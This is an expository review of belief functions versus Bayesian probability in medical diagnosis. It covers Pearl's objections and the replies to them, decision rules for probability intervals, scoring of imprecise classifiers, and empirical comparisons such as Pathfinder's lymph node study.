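Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped develop Bayesian networks, defends filling the gaps in a model with reasonable assumptions, a strategy Pearl calls "model completion". In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl compares a missing probability to the mass of an object nobody has managed to weigh. Failing to measure the mass is no reason to doubt that the object has one. Pearl adds that a completed model can use reliable knowledge about which variables are independent, and that belief functions often can't express this knowledge.

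Belief functions also need numbers from experts. Lemmer argues in *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"* that these numbers are harder to obtain than probabilities, because there are more of them and their meaning is less intuitive.

### Are the extra masses necessary?

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, questions whether belief functions add anything once a base rate is available. To combine a finding with a base rate, a program needs only each disease's plausibility given the finding. In the two-disease example, these plausibilities are the original 0.8 and 0.3. Calculating the masses of 0.56, 0.06 and 0.24 first gives the same result, 2.6%.

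Pearl sees a use for belief functions in translating what people say. Someone who is "only 20% sure" that a patient has a disease usually means to offer some evidence for the disease, although a probability of 20% could be evidence against it. Pearl would treat support of degree p as a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p). Support of 0.6 then becomes a ratio of 2.5, which raises a base rate of 1% to about 2.5%. In the later rejoinder, Pearl complained that nobody had explained what this translation would lose.

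Keeping only the plausibilities of single diseases loses the belief in groups of diseases, which those plausibilities don't determine. That belief may help explain the evidence to a physician, but it doesn't affect the final probabilities if a full base rate is added later.

### Provable or true?

Pearl's main objection is that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a hypothesis, while a doctor needs the probability that the hypothesis is true. One of Pearl's examples uses Gordon and Shortliffe's jaundice patient. Suppose the patient definitely has hepatitis or cirrhosis, and a complication develops in 90% of patients with hepatitis and 70% of those with cirrhosis (both percentages are invented). The probability of the complication must then be between 70% and 90%, whichever disease is more common.

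Many expert systems of the time turned each such rule into a separate belief function and combined these functions with Dempster's rule. This gives the complication a belief of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, the probability that both rules hold, in which case the complication follows whichever disease the patient has. If hepatitis were divided into five forms, each with a 90% risk of the complication, the belief would fall to 0.41 even though no patient's risk had changed.

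Pearl makes the same point about repairing electrical circuits. An engineer deciding whether to replace a component wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, not how likely it is that no other explanation remains. A physician deciding whether to treat a disease is in much the same position.

Sometimes the probability that a claim can be proved is the right one to calculate. In an email, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (1999), Pearl describes a teacher who hates working on Tuesdays and wants to know the chance of being *forced* to. The teacher can talk their way out of a Tuesday class if a timetable without one is possible, so they need the probability that no such timetable exists. Pearl concludes that belief functions suit problems with strict rules, such as timetabling, and lists medical diagnosis among the areas to exclude because its rules have exceptions.

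The same calculation can also leave out relevant evidence. In the three prisoners puzzle, restated earlier with diseases A, B and C, a laboratory truthfully reports either "not B" or "not C". Pearl's variant uses 1,000 jailers, so in the medical version 1,000 laboratories independently report "not B" and none reports "not C". If the patient had disease A, each laboratory could have made either report, so their agreement strongly suggests disease C. Dempster's rule still gives A and C one half each, because both remain compatible with every report.

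A Bayesian also needs an assumption about how the laboratories choose. If they all had the same strong preference for reporting "not B", their agreement would mean very little. But a Bayesian model can give this possibility a probability, whereas Dempster's rule gives one half whether there are two laboratories or 1,000.

### The replies to Pearl

Smets denies that belief is a probability of provability, because the transferable belief model assumes no underlying probability. He also points out that probabilities of provability would need a different updating rule from Dempster's, unless the new evidence changes what can be proved. This separates the two theories mathematically, but it doesn't explain why an opinion about the complication should have a strength of 0.63 when the complication's probability is at least 70%.

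Pearl's rejoinder reports how Smets defended a similar result. Three possible killers each choose a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife with probability 0.8. One of the three will be selected as the killer, but nobody knows how. The belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Smets suggested that someone who prefers knives might select the killer after learning which weapon each had chosen. The killer would then be certain to use a gun only if all three had chosen guns.

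Pearl asks what happens if we know that the killer is selected before the weapons are chosen. The probability of a gun is then 0.2, but Pearl doubts that the transferable belief model can express this extra knowledge. Smets's defence is even weaker in the jaundice example. The 90% and 70% are frequencies among people who have each disease, so no method of selection can bring the overall frequency below 70%.

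Smets makes a more practical case in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (1999). He concedes that if a probability model's assumptions are close to reality, the probability solution is often optimal and belief functions are useless. But he argues that belief functions are more robust when the assumptions are wrong, as one researcher reported for missile recognition. This is a better argument than the claim that belief functions need no prior, because researchers can test it by giving both methods the same faulty assumptions and counting the errors.

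In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Glenn Shafer rejects Pearl's starting point, arguing that the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence sometimes "simply does not exist". Suppose Betty says that a tree has fallen on Shafer's car, and 90% of similar witnesses have been reliable in the past. Shafer gives her report a belief of 0.9 without first estimating how often trees fall on cars. He is uneasy with the word "provability" because it suggests a fixed link between reliable witnesses and fallen trees, when other witnesses in the group were talking about entirely different things.

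Shafer holds that people construct probabilities by comparing their evidence with games of chance, and that sometimes no comparison is convincing. Belief functions are useful when past cases help with separate parts of a question but no single group of cases fits the whole. This could describe a patient with an unusual combination of findings, but it fits a positive mammogram much less well, because there are records of how common breast cancer is among women who have mammograms. Shafer also agrees that a few solid frequencies are often much more useful than extensive subjective judgement, which in diagnosis is a reason to find the base rate.

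Shafer says that Dempster's rule doesn't apply to the three prisoners problem, because the jailer's choice of what to reveal is biased. Ordinary Bayesian updating goes wrong in the same way if it ignores how the jailer chose, which is a fair reply to the charge that only belief functions have this problem. But Shafer's answer also means that a physician must know how a report came about before using Dempster's rule, and this may be as hard to find out as a base rate.

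Computer scientist Greg Provan took a middle position in *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992). He accepted Pearl's argument under its stated assumptions, but asked whether a number's meaning must always be independent of the process that produced it. A belief of 0.63 could instead summarise how a particular set of arguments supports a conclusion. Pearl found "little comfort" in this and asked for cases in which such numbers could be used safely.

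A clinic would also need a way to check these numbers. It can compare probabilities with how often patients turn out to have the disease, but a belief of 0.7 in Smets's sense doesn't predict that frequency. In *Evidence Against Evidence Theory*, Kłopotek and Matuszewski (2017) say that the greatest weakness of Dempster–Shafer theory appears to be its relationship to frequencies, and they propose a new frequency-based interpretation to fix it.

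## How does an interval become a decision to treat, test or wait?

A physician who has only an interval for the probability of disease still has to decide what to do. With a single probability, the decision depends on whether it is above a threshold. An interval can include values on both sides of that threshold, and different rules for handling this case can lead to different decisions.

### The treatment threshold

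Suppose that treatment gains 7 units of health for a patient who has the disease and loses 3 for one who doesn't, both compared with no treatment. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain from treatment is

$$7p - 3(1-p) = 10p - 3$$

The expected net benefit of treatment is positive when the probability of disease, p, is above 30%, so the physician should treat above this threshold and withhold treatment below it. In general, the threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit.

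In the earlier example, the patient's base rate was between 1% and 5% and the test came back positive. The probability of disease is between 15% and 49%, so the expected gain from treatment is between −1.5 and 1.9. If the whole probability interval were above the 30% treatment threshold, every reasonable rule would lead to treatment. Because the threshold falls inside the interval, the decision depends on which rule is used.

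| Rule | How it works | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | Choose the option with the highest minimum expected gain | Withhold (0 against −1.5) |
| Best best case | Choose the option with the highest maximum expected gain | Treat (1.9 against 0) |
| Maximality | Drop an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the interval | Both stay open |
| E-admissibility | Keep an option only if it is the best one at some probability in the interval | Both stay open |
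| Pignistic probability | Turn the interval into one probability, here 32%, and apply the threshold | Treat (0.2 against 0) |

*Interval Criterion-Based Evidential Set-Valued Classification* (Imoussaten and Montmain, 2024) describes versions of the worst-case, best-case and pignistic rules for belief functions. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility.

Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose a milder drug gains 3 for a patient with the disease and loses 1.5 for one without it. At a 15% probability of disease, it is better than the full treatment, and at 49% it is better than no treatment. Neither option beats it throughout the interval, so maximality keeps it. But at every probability, either the full treatment or no treatment is better than the milder drug, so E-admissibility drops it.

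Less obviously, the worst-case rule's recommendation can depend on how outcomes are scored, even when the treatment threshold stays the same. Suppose the physician rates each patient's overall health: 100 for a healthy person without treatment, 97 for a healthy person with it, 80 for a treated patient with the disease and 73 for an untreated one. Treatment still adds 7 points for a patient with the disease and takes 3 from a healthy person, so the threshold is still 30%. But the worst case for both options is now a 49% probability of disease, where treatment scores 88.7 and no treatment scores 86.8, so the rule now recommends treatment. A physician who uses this rule therefore has to justify the scale as well as the interval.

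A good argument supports the worst-case rule when a program gives only a set of possible diagnoses. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that if the set contains the right diagnosis with high probability, choosing the action with the best worst case within the set gives the best guarantee available. But the rule can be overly cautious. If the set is "disease or no disease", it withholds treatment however probable the disease is, because the worst-case loss is 3 with treatment and 0 without it.

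### When to order another test

In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added testing to the choice between treating and withholding treatment. Their method has two thresholds, like the three-way decisions described earlier.

Suppose a second, independent test has the same sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, and does 0.5 units of harm. If the physician treats only after a positive result, the expected gain from testing is

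$$0.90 \times 7p - 0.05 \times 3(1-p) - 0.5 = 6.45p - 0.65$$

Testing is better than withholding treatment if p is above 10%, and better than treating immediately if p is below 66%. The interval from 15% to 49% lies between these thresholds, so testing is now the best choice under every rule in the table. A positive result would move the interval to 77%–94% and a negative one to 2%–9%, so either result would determine whether to treat.

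A book from the National Academies Press explains that a test is useful only if it can move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In its example, the probability would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, and many physicians would think the test wasn't worth doing. When the probability is an interval, a result settles the decision only if it moves the whole interval to one side of the threshold.

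A Bayesian with any single probability between 15% and 49% would also order the second test, so the case for it doesn't depend on using an interval. If the test did 1.5 units of harm, testing would be best only between 26% and 38%. Withholding treatment, testing and treating would then each be best for some probability in the interval, so E-admissibility would permit all three. An undecided physician therefore has a reason to look for a test, but not to order every test available.

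These calculations use fixed values for sensitivity and specificity. But many tests return a number, and the best cut-off for calling it positive depends on how probable the disease was before the test. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that threshold models that ignore this lead to too little testing.

An open verdict is much less useful if no test is available. Waiting can serve as a test if the disease will become apparent before it does lasting harm. Otherwise, waiting means withholding treatment, one of the two options the physician couldn't choose between. Levi's full theory adds further conditions that depend on the decision-maker's values, which in medicine could include how much the patient fears the side effects. These conditions are sensible, but the patient's preferences should already be part of the 7 and the 3.

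### Smets's argument for a single probability

The *pignistic* probability takes its name from *pignus*, a Latin word for a bet. It divides each mass equally among the diagnoses in its set:

$$\text{BetP}(\theta) = \sum_{A \ni \theta} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}$$

The interval from 15% to 49% corresponds to masses of 0.15 on "disease", 0.51 on "no disease" and 0.34 on the whole frame. Half of the 0.34 goes to "disease", which gives 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32.

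Smets (1990), in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, accepts the Bayesian view that coherent decisions require probabilities, but does not accept that beliefs must be probabilities too. To make a decision, he divides any belief assigned to a group of diagnoses equally among them. His argument for equal division can be illustrated with a coin that decides which of two patients a physician will see. The physician could convert the beliefs about each patient into probabilities and then average them, or average the beliefs first and then convert the average. Smets requires both methods to give the same answer. He also requires that renaming the diagnoses makes no difference, that an impossible diagnosis gets a probability of 0, and that beliefs which are already probabilities stay the same. Equal division is the only way of converting beliefs that meets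 all these requirements.

The argument depends mainly on the requirement about the coin. Smets (2005) argues that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must accept this requirement. But people who use maximality or the worst-case rule have already rejected that theory for cases where the probabilities are unknown, so the argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

Smets argues that even if decisions need a single probability, keeping the belief function makes a difference when new evidence arrives. In the jaundice example with masses of 0.6 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis} and 0.4 on the whole frame, hepatitis and cirrhosis each have a pignistic probability of 40%. If a test then rules out hepatitis, updating the masses first gives cirrhosis a probability of 73%, while updating the pignistic probabilities directly gives 67%. The higher figure depends on transferring all of the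 0.6 to cirrhosis, which, as explained earlier, isn't always justified.

The main objection is that equal division brings back the principle of indifference, which belief functions were meant to avoid. Smets calls the method a generalised version of that principle. If the physician splits "no disease" into two harmless conditions, the frame has three entries, so "disease" gets only a third of the 0.34 and its probability falls from 32% to 26%. That is below the threshold, so the physician withholds treatment, although nothing about the patient has changed. By splitting one entry or the other finely enough, someone could get close to any probability between 15% and 49%.

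When the beliefs come from a set of probability distributions, Smets proposes dividing the weight among the distributions instead of among the diagnoses. His 1994 paper *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* shows that this is equivalent to treating every distribution in the set as equally likely and averaging them. For the interval from 15% to 49%, this again gives 32%. A Bayesian with a flat prior over the interval would make the same decision.

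### The betting argument

Bayesians have a well-known argument that a rational person's beliefs must be single probabilities. It has four premises.

1. For a ticket that pays $100 if the patient has the disease, a person has one fair price, at which they would either buy or sell.
2. Someone who would accept each of several bets separately would accept them all together.
3. If the prices break the rules of probability, some combination of the bets guarantees a loss.
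4. A rational person doesn't accept a guaranteed loss.

The third premise is a mathematical theorem. For example, someone who pays $60 for a ticket on "disease" and $60 for one on "no disease" spends $120 and gets back $100 whether or not the patient has the disease.

Walley rejects the first premise because his theory allows separate buying and selling prices. Someone with an interval of 15% to 49% would pay up to $15 for the ticket on "disease" and up to $51 for the one on "no disease". Buying both would cost at most $66 and is certain to pay $100, so there is no guaranteed loss. If they sold both tickets, they would receive at least $49 + $85 = $134 and pay out $100. The argument therefore shows that prices must be consistent with each other, but it only assumes that each bet has a single price.

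Smets argued in 1993 that no set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone who uses the transferable belief model, even though the model doesn't update by Bayes' theorem. The laboratory example, where pricing bets by Dempster's rule guaranteed a loss, is hard to reconcile with that claim.

Single probabilities also have a defence that doesn't involve bets. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) shows that choosing the option with the highest expected benefit produces the greatest total benefit if the predictions are calibrated within each group of cases with the same utility (the same amount at stake). This argument is more practical for a hospital, which can check calibration in its records. But it doesn't help a physician who knows only that the base rate is between 1% and 5%, because nobody can yet say which single probability would be calibrated.

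### Two bets in a row

Walley's two prices prevent guaranteed losses, but they can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on whether it will rain. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit.

Someone with a single probability of rain should accept bet A if that probability is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%, so they will always accept at least one. But if their probability is an interval from 10% to 80%, maximality and E-admissibility allow them to accept or refuse each bet. Someone offered A and then B could turn down both, even if they knew from the start that both would be offered. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this.

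The same could happen with two drugs. Suppose a patient has either disease X or disease Y. The first drug gives a benefit of 15 units if the disease is Y and does 10 units of harm if it is X. The second does the reverse. A physician might reasonably decide against the first drug on Monday and the second on Tuesday, which would leave the patient 5 units worse off than if they had been given both, whichever disease it is.

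Elga considers several ways to repair the rules and rejects them all.

- The person could bet according to the midpoint of the interval, which is 45%. But someone who objects to an exact probability of 45% should also object to valuing a $100 ticket at exactly $45.
- Rejecting A could narrow the interval to 60%–80%, so that the person then accepts B. But the person would be changing their mind about the weather without any new evidence.
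- The person could make a plan when rejecting A, or judge the two choices as a sequence. But by the time they are offered B, the possible winnings and losses are the same as if A had never existed. Elga argues that someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

Levi accepts that a rational person may reject both bets and denies that the person must use the same probability in both choices. Other philosophers think that people should sometimes stick to a plan even when it no longer serves their immediate interests. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* challenges Elga's case for the principle that rules out rejecting both bets.

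Under the worst-case rule, someone who looks ahead will accept both A and B. They will see that if they accept A, they will also accept B, because both together guarantee $5 while A alone could have an expected loss of $5. Elga's original paper listed a version of this rule among those that can permit rejecting both, but *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) lists that passage among the original paper's errors.

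Elga's example is a serious problem for anyone who applies maximality to one choice at a time, but less so for a clinic that can compare whole courses of treatment in advance. Maximality would then exclude "neither drug", because it is worse than "both drugs" at every probability. The clinic would still have to make sure that the physician on Tuesday knew what happened on Monday.

### Scoring a set of diagnoses

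To compare a program that names one disease with one that sometimes names several, researchers need a way to score sets of diagnoses. *Coverage* is the share of sets that contain the right diagnosis, but a program can reach 100% by listing every disease, so researchers also report the average set size. *Bagging of Credal Decision Trees for Imprecise Classification*, by Moral-García, Mantas and colleagues, uses several such measures, including *determinacy*, the share of cases with a single answer.

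*Discounted accuracy* combines coverage and size by giving a set of k diagnoses a score of 1/k if it contains the right one and 0 otherwise. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) justifies this with a betting game. A program that has narrowed the possibilities to k diagnoses could pick one at random and, whenever the set contains the right diagnosis, be right 1/k of the time. The set scores 1/k because the program can't guarantee a higher rate.

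They also show that the score gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose one physician always lists all n possible diseases and another always names one at random. Both average 1/n, although the first is honest about not knowing. Zaffalon and colleagues give credit for this honesty by assuming that people are averse to risk. The first physician scores 1/n for every patient, while the second sometimes scores 1 and usually 0. A risk-averse person prefers the steady score, so a pair of diseases that includes the right one should score more than 0.5.

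The table compares two invented programs on 100 patients. Program 1 always names one disease. Program 2 names one disease for 70 patients and two for the other 30.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct single diagnoses | 75 of 100 | 60 of 70 |
| Pairs that include the right disease | – | 28 of 30 |
| Coverage | 75% | 88% |
| Average set size | 1 | 1.3 |
| Discounted accuracy | 0.75 | 0.74 |
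| Score if a correct pair is worth 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Score if a correct pair is worth 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Which classifier scores higher depends on the value given to an answer that names two classes. For two-class problems, Zaffalon and colleagues suggested a value between 0.6 and 0.8 and used 0.65. In one of their experiments, on a standard data set of chess endgames, the naive credal classifier scored slightly higher than naive Bayes at that value, but would have scored slightly lower at 0.6.

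Zaffalon and colleagues point out that the extra credit suits a patient, who cares about one diagnosis. Over many predictions, luck evens out, and listing every class loses its advantage over guessing at random. A hospital that cared only about its total number of correct diagnoses would therefore have little reason to give extra credit. But none of these scores measures how a physician uses a pair of diagnoses, for example to order a test that distinguishes them, and this use may be the main benefit of naming both.

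In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) propose a way to find how much users value an answer that names two classes instead of one. The user sees the results of two programs on a few cases and says which program they prefer. For example, one program might always name a single class and be right in 80% of cases, while the other gives a correct single answer in 65% and a correct pair in 20%. If a correct single answer counts as 1, someone who prefers the second program must value a correct pair at more than 0.75, because 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80. Each answer from the user halves the range of possible values. On standard data sets, the procedure found the target value after showing only a few cases.

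### When some mistakes are worse than others

A score based only on the number of diagnoses a program names penalizes a missed cancer no more than a missed case of flu. *A Bayesian Imprecise Classification method that weights instances using the error costs* (Moral-García, Coolen-Maturi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an older patient in poor health who has either flu or COVID-19. Mistaking COVID-19 for flu is probably worse than the reverse, so a program that names both is safer than one that always picks flu.

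An earlier version of the naive credal classifier calculates an interval for the expected penalty of naming each disease and drops diseases whose penalty is clearly too high. Moral-García and colleagues instead give more weight to past patients whose diseases carry a high penalty if missed. They compared the two methods on 34 data sets with five sets of penalties. When their method named several classes, it named fewer than the earlier one, but its mistakes in those cases usually carried higher penalties. On a measure that combines penalties with the number of classes named, it did as well as the earlier method or significantly better. However, the penalties were either all equal or based on how common each class was, so the results don't show which method would do less harm to patients.

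The combined measure also has a weakness as a guide to treatment. It penalises a set only when the right diagnosis is missing, so a pair that includes a dangerous disease scores the same as a pair of mild ones if each contains the right diagnosis. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) reports that programs can find the best set quickly when all mistakes are equally bad. Its authors know of no score that handles unequal costs, has the desirable properties and is also efficient to optimise.

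### Scoring an interval

A single probability is easier to score than an interval, because some scores reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. One such score penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects the smallest penalty by reporting 30%. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*.

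Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score does the same for imprecise forecasts. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, explain that any such score must either give up the incentive for honesty or let some more precise forecasts beat imprecise ones. They prove a similar result, and a simple case shows why it holds. For someone who believes exactly 30%, reporting "30%" must score better on average than reporting "15% to 49%". For someone who believes "15% to 49%", reporting that interval must score at least as well on average as any other report at every probability in it, including 30%. These requirements contradict each other, because at 30% the interval would have to score both worse than "30%" and at least as well.

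Singh and colleagues found a way to reward honest interval forecasts when someone will use them to make a decision. Suppose a hospital pays a forecaster a share of the benefit from its decisions. If the hospital always acts on the lower end of the interval, a forecaster who believes "15% to 49%" can report "15%" and be paid the same. The hospital should instead announce that it will choose a point in the interval at random after it receives the report. If the forecaster judges possible reports by the same random rule, both ends of the interval affect that judgment, and an honest report is the forecaster's best choice.

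This would be hard to use in a clinic, because the physician would have to choose at random how cautious to be with each patient. A choice between treating and withholding treatment is also too coarse, because reports of 35% and 60% both lead to treatment and earn the same payment. The method requires a decision with more levels, such as the size of a dose.

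## What have studies comparing the methods on patients found?

Few researchers have run Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods on the same patients. In the most detailed comparison, on lymph node diseases, a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory performed much worse than a Bayesian one, but it left out much of the theory. Most of the studies that favour belief functions or credal sets used small samples or compared them with weak alternatives.

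### Lymph node diseases

Pathfinder was a Stanford expert system that helped pathologists identify diseases from lymph node samples. It covered 51 diseases (24 benign diseases and 27 lymphomas) and more than 130 possible findings. Its developers first used a method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, and the pathologist who supplied the system's knowledge thought it worked fairly well. They then switched to Bayes' theorem without telling him. After a few cases, he asked what they had done to the program and called it "fantastic".

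Heckerman, one of the developers, followed this up with a formal test in 1988, reported in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013). The three methods used the same numbers from the same expert for the base rate of each disease and the probability of each finding in patients with that disease.

- *Simple Bayes* is Heckerman's name for naive Bayes.
- *Odds-likelihood* treats each disease as a separate yes-or-no question. It multiplies the odds of the disease by a likelihood ratio for each finding, then rescales the results for all the diseases so that they add up to 1. MYCIN's formula is closely related.
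- *Naive Dempster–Shafer*, as Heckerman calls it, also treats each disease separately. Each finding gives the disease a mass equal to the probability of the disease given that finding alone, and the rest stays uncommitted. Dempster's rule combines the masses, and the program rescales the results.

Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to the expert, with no diagnosis repeated. A trainee pathologist recorded the findings at the microscope. The expert saw only the list of findings, gave his own probabilities for the 51 diseases, and then rated each method's probabilities from 0 to 10 for how well they matched his beliefs. The three sets of probabilities appeared in a random order for each case. Two cases were excluded because their findings confused the expert and led both simple Bayes and odds-likelihood to give every disease a probability of 0.

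A second measure accounted for how harmful each mistake would be. The expert imagined having each disease and receiving each possible diagnosis, and said what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to avoid that situation. These risks were measured in *micromorts*, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million risk of death. He rated taking unnecessary antibiotics for several weeks at 10 micromorts. He rated mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection far higher, because prompt treatment cured 90% of patients and late treatment fewer than 20%.

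The table compares each method's diagnosis with the best one according to the expert's probabilities, which he could revise after seeing the methods' results. The excess loss is the average harm from choosing a diagnosis other than the best one.

| Method | Expert's rating out of 10 | Cases with the best diagnosis | Excess loss in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
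| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

Using naive Dempster–Shafer instead of simple Bayes was as bad as adding a 1% risk of death for each patient. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The expert rated naive Dempster–Shafer close to zero, even though it chose the best diagnosis in half the cases, because the rating covered the probabilities of all 51 diseases.

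Odds-likelihood led to the same losses as simple Bayes, but the expert liked its probabilities less. In an example adapted from Heckerman that shows why the methods differ, three diseases are equally common, and a finding has a probability of 0.8 under the first, 0.6 under the second and 0.2 under the third. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease 95%. Odds-likelihood gives it only 57% and the second disease 43%, because the finding is more common in the second disease (0.6) than in the other two on average (0.5), so each finding counts as evidence for the second disease. In five of the 24 cases, the expert preferred odds-likelihood's flatter probabilities. Heckerman thinks related findings had made simple Bayes overconfident in those cases.

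Choosing the diagnosis with the lowest expected loss instead of the most probable one reduced that loss by only 20 micromorts. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95% of the probability was on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so the decision was seldom close.

### Did Pathfinder test Dempster–Shafer theory?

Unlike the full theory, naive Dempster–Shafer wrongly counts the base rate once for every finding and ignores evidence against a disease.

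Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and ten findings have nothing to do with it. The probability of the disease given any one of these findings is still 10%, so each contributes a mass of 0.1. Together they give the disease a score of

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If an eleventh finding rules out the disease, it contributes a mass of 0 and the score stays at 0.65. Rescaling all the diseases' scores at the end corrects neither error. Heckerman suspects that ignoring contrary evidence did more damage than counting the base rates repeatedly. He describes the method's inventors, himself included, as novices at the time.

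A correct Dempster–Shafer calculation would have performed the same as simple Bayes, because the expert had supplied a precise base rate for every disease and a precise probability for every finding. With such inputs, the generalised Bayesian theorem gives the same answer as the ordinary one. The study therefore could not have shown an advantage for belief functions. It did refute a view that Heckerman had heard at several workshops, that the choice of inference method hardly matters in large, real systems.

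The evidence is also narrower than the large difference in losses suggests. One expert supplied the probabilities, costs, ratings and standard for a good diagnosis, so the results show how well each method agreed with him, not how often it found the patient's disease. Heckerman chose this standard because a good decision can turn out badly by chance. But a method could score well by repeating the expert's mistakes. Heckerman also weighted the cases by how common each disease was, so the averages depend mainly on a few common diseases.

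### Liver disease in dogs

A veterinary project at the University of Guelph in Canada came closer to using the full theory, because it assigned masses to sets of diseases. *Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* (Deutsch-McLeish, Yao and Stirtzinger, 2013) describes this work, which dates from about 1990. The patients were dogs with liver disease. Clinicians could tell whether a dog had liver disease about 75% of the time, but could name the type only about 15% of the time. A biopsy can settle the diagnosis but is risky and costs about 20 times as much as laboratory tests.

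The researchers had 241 past cases and 40 blood measurements, and they divided each measurement into low, normal and high ranges. Because they had so few cases, they merged 30 diseases into 14 groups. They then tested several ways of turning the records into belief masses, using 40 new dogs whose diagnoses came from a biopsy or a post-mortem examination.

Suppose that 40% of past dogs with a high level of some enzyme had disease A, 30% had B, 20% had C and 10% had D. Two of the methods start with the most common disease and add others until the set covers more than half of the dogs, so {A, B} gets a mass of 0.7, but they treat the remaining 0.3 differently. A third method, suggested in Shafer's 1976 book, spreads the mass over nested sets. The table shows the masses in this invented example and the results for the 40 dogs.

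| Method | Masses in the example | Right disease named alone | Right disease in a larger set | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest goes to the other diseases seen with the finding | 0.7 on {A, B}, 0.3 on {C, D} | 65% | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Rest goes to the whole frame | 0.7 on {A, B}, 0.3 on Ω | 42.5% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Shafer's suggestion | 0.25 each on {A}, {A, B}, {A, B, C} and Ω | 35% | 2.5% | 62.5% |

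The first method did significantly better than the other two. This counts against the argument that belief functions help by representing ignorance, because that method never leaves any mass on the whole frame. It treats the frequencies in 241 records as exact, so a disease that never occurred with a particular finding in those records gets a plausibility of 0, even if it's merely rare.

Deutsch-McLeish and colleagues also asked an expert for masses. With the expert's masses alone, the program named the right disease by itself in only 9% of cases, although half of its answers were larger sets that included it. Using the expert's masses only for the ranges on which the expert had an opinion, and the data for the rest, gave 61%, which is not significantly different from the 65% for data alone. But if the expert had an opinion on any range of a test, another version discarded the data for all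 three ranges of that test, and its success rate was just 30%. In other words, it replaced useful records with "don't know". (The 9% and 61% seem to rest on about 22 and 28 dogs, since no whole number out of 40 gives the exact percentages.)

Averaged over several methods, removing some of the correlated blood tests reduced the share of wrong answers from 42.5% to between 23% and 37%. The share of exact answers stayed about the same or fell, so the improvement came from an increase in answers that listed several diseases, including the right one. One would expect this if using related tests had meant counting the same evidence more than once.

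The program's 65% and the clinicians' 15% aren't comparable, because the clinicians' figure is a general estimate, not their score on these 40 dogs, and the program had to choose from only 14 groups. With 40 dogs, the program's true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. The researchers also tried many versions on the same test cases, which makes the best result look better than it is.

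The comparison's main weakness is that it did not include a Bayesian method. In earlier work on abdominal problems in horses, the Guelph group had found that weights of evidence, a method similar to Bayes, did at least as well as every other method they tried. Running it on the dogs' cases would have shown whether the belief functions did any better.

### Rare bone diseases

Bone dysplasias are genetic disorders of the skeleton, most of which affect fewer than one in 10,000 births. With so few patients, it's hard to estimate how often each disease causes each abnormality. Supporters recommend Dempster–Shafer theory for problems like this. Paul, Groza and colleagues (2012), in *Decision Support Methods for Finding Phenotype — Disorder Associations*, tested it on 283 patients from a European network to which clinicians refer difficult cases. Each patient had one of six diseases, and the correct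 answer was the diagnosis agreed on by the network's expert panel.

Their program first searches past cases for rules linking abnormalities to a disease. It uses each rule's *confidence*, the share of patients with those abnormalities who had the disease, as a mass. It then calculates a belief for each disease from all the rules that fit the patient. Paul and colleagues trained the program on four fifths of the patients, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until it had diagnosed every patient.

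The table compares it with five standard machine-learning methods. The third column gives the share of patients with each disease whom the method diagnosed correctly, averaged over the six diseases. The last row shows the result of giving every patient the most common diagnosis, which 101 of the 283 had.

| Method | Correct diagnoses | Average for each disease |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with Dempster–Shafer theory | 47.4% | 34.9% |
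| Naive Bayes | 44.1% | 25.1% |
| Support vector machine | 41.1% | 31.1% |
| Random forest | 36.9% | 27.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.2% | 20.3% |
| Decision tree | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| Most common diagnosis for everyone | 35.7% | 16.7% |

Two of the competing programs did worse than a program that ignores the patient's data, and a third barely did better, so beating them is weak evidence for the new program. Naive Bayes, a stronger competitor, correctly diagnosed nearly 98% of patients with the most common disease, compared with 59% for the new program, but it missed every patient with one of the rarer diseases.

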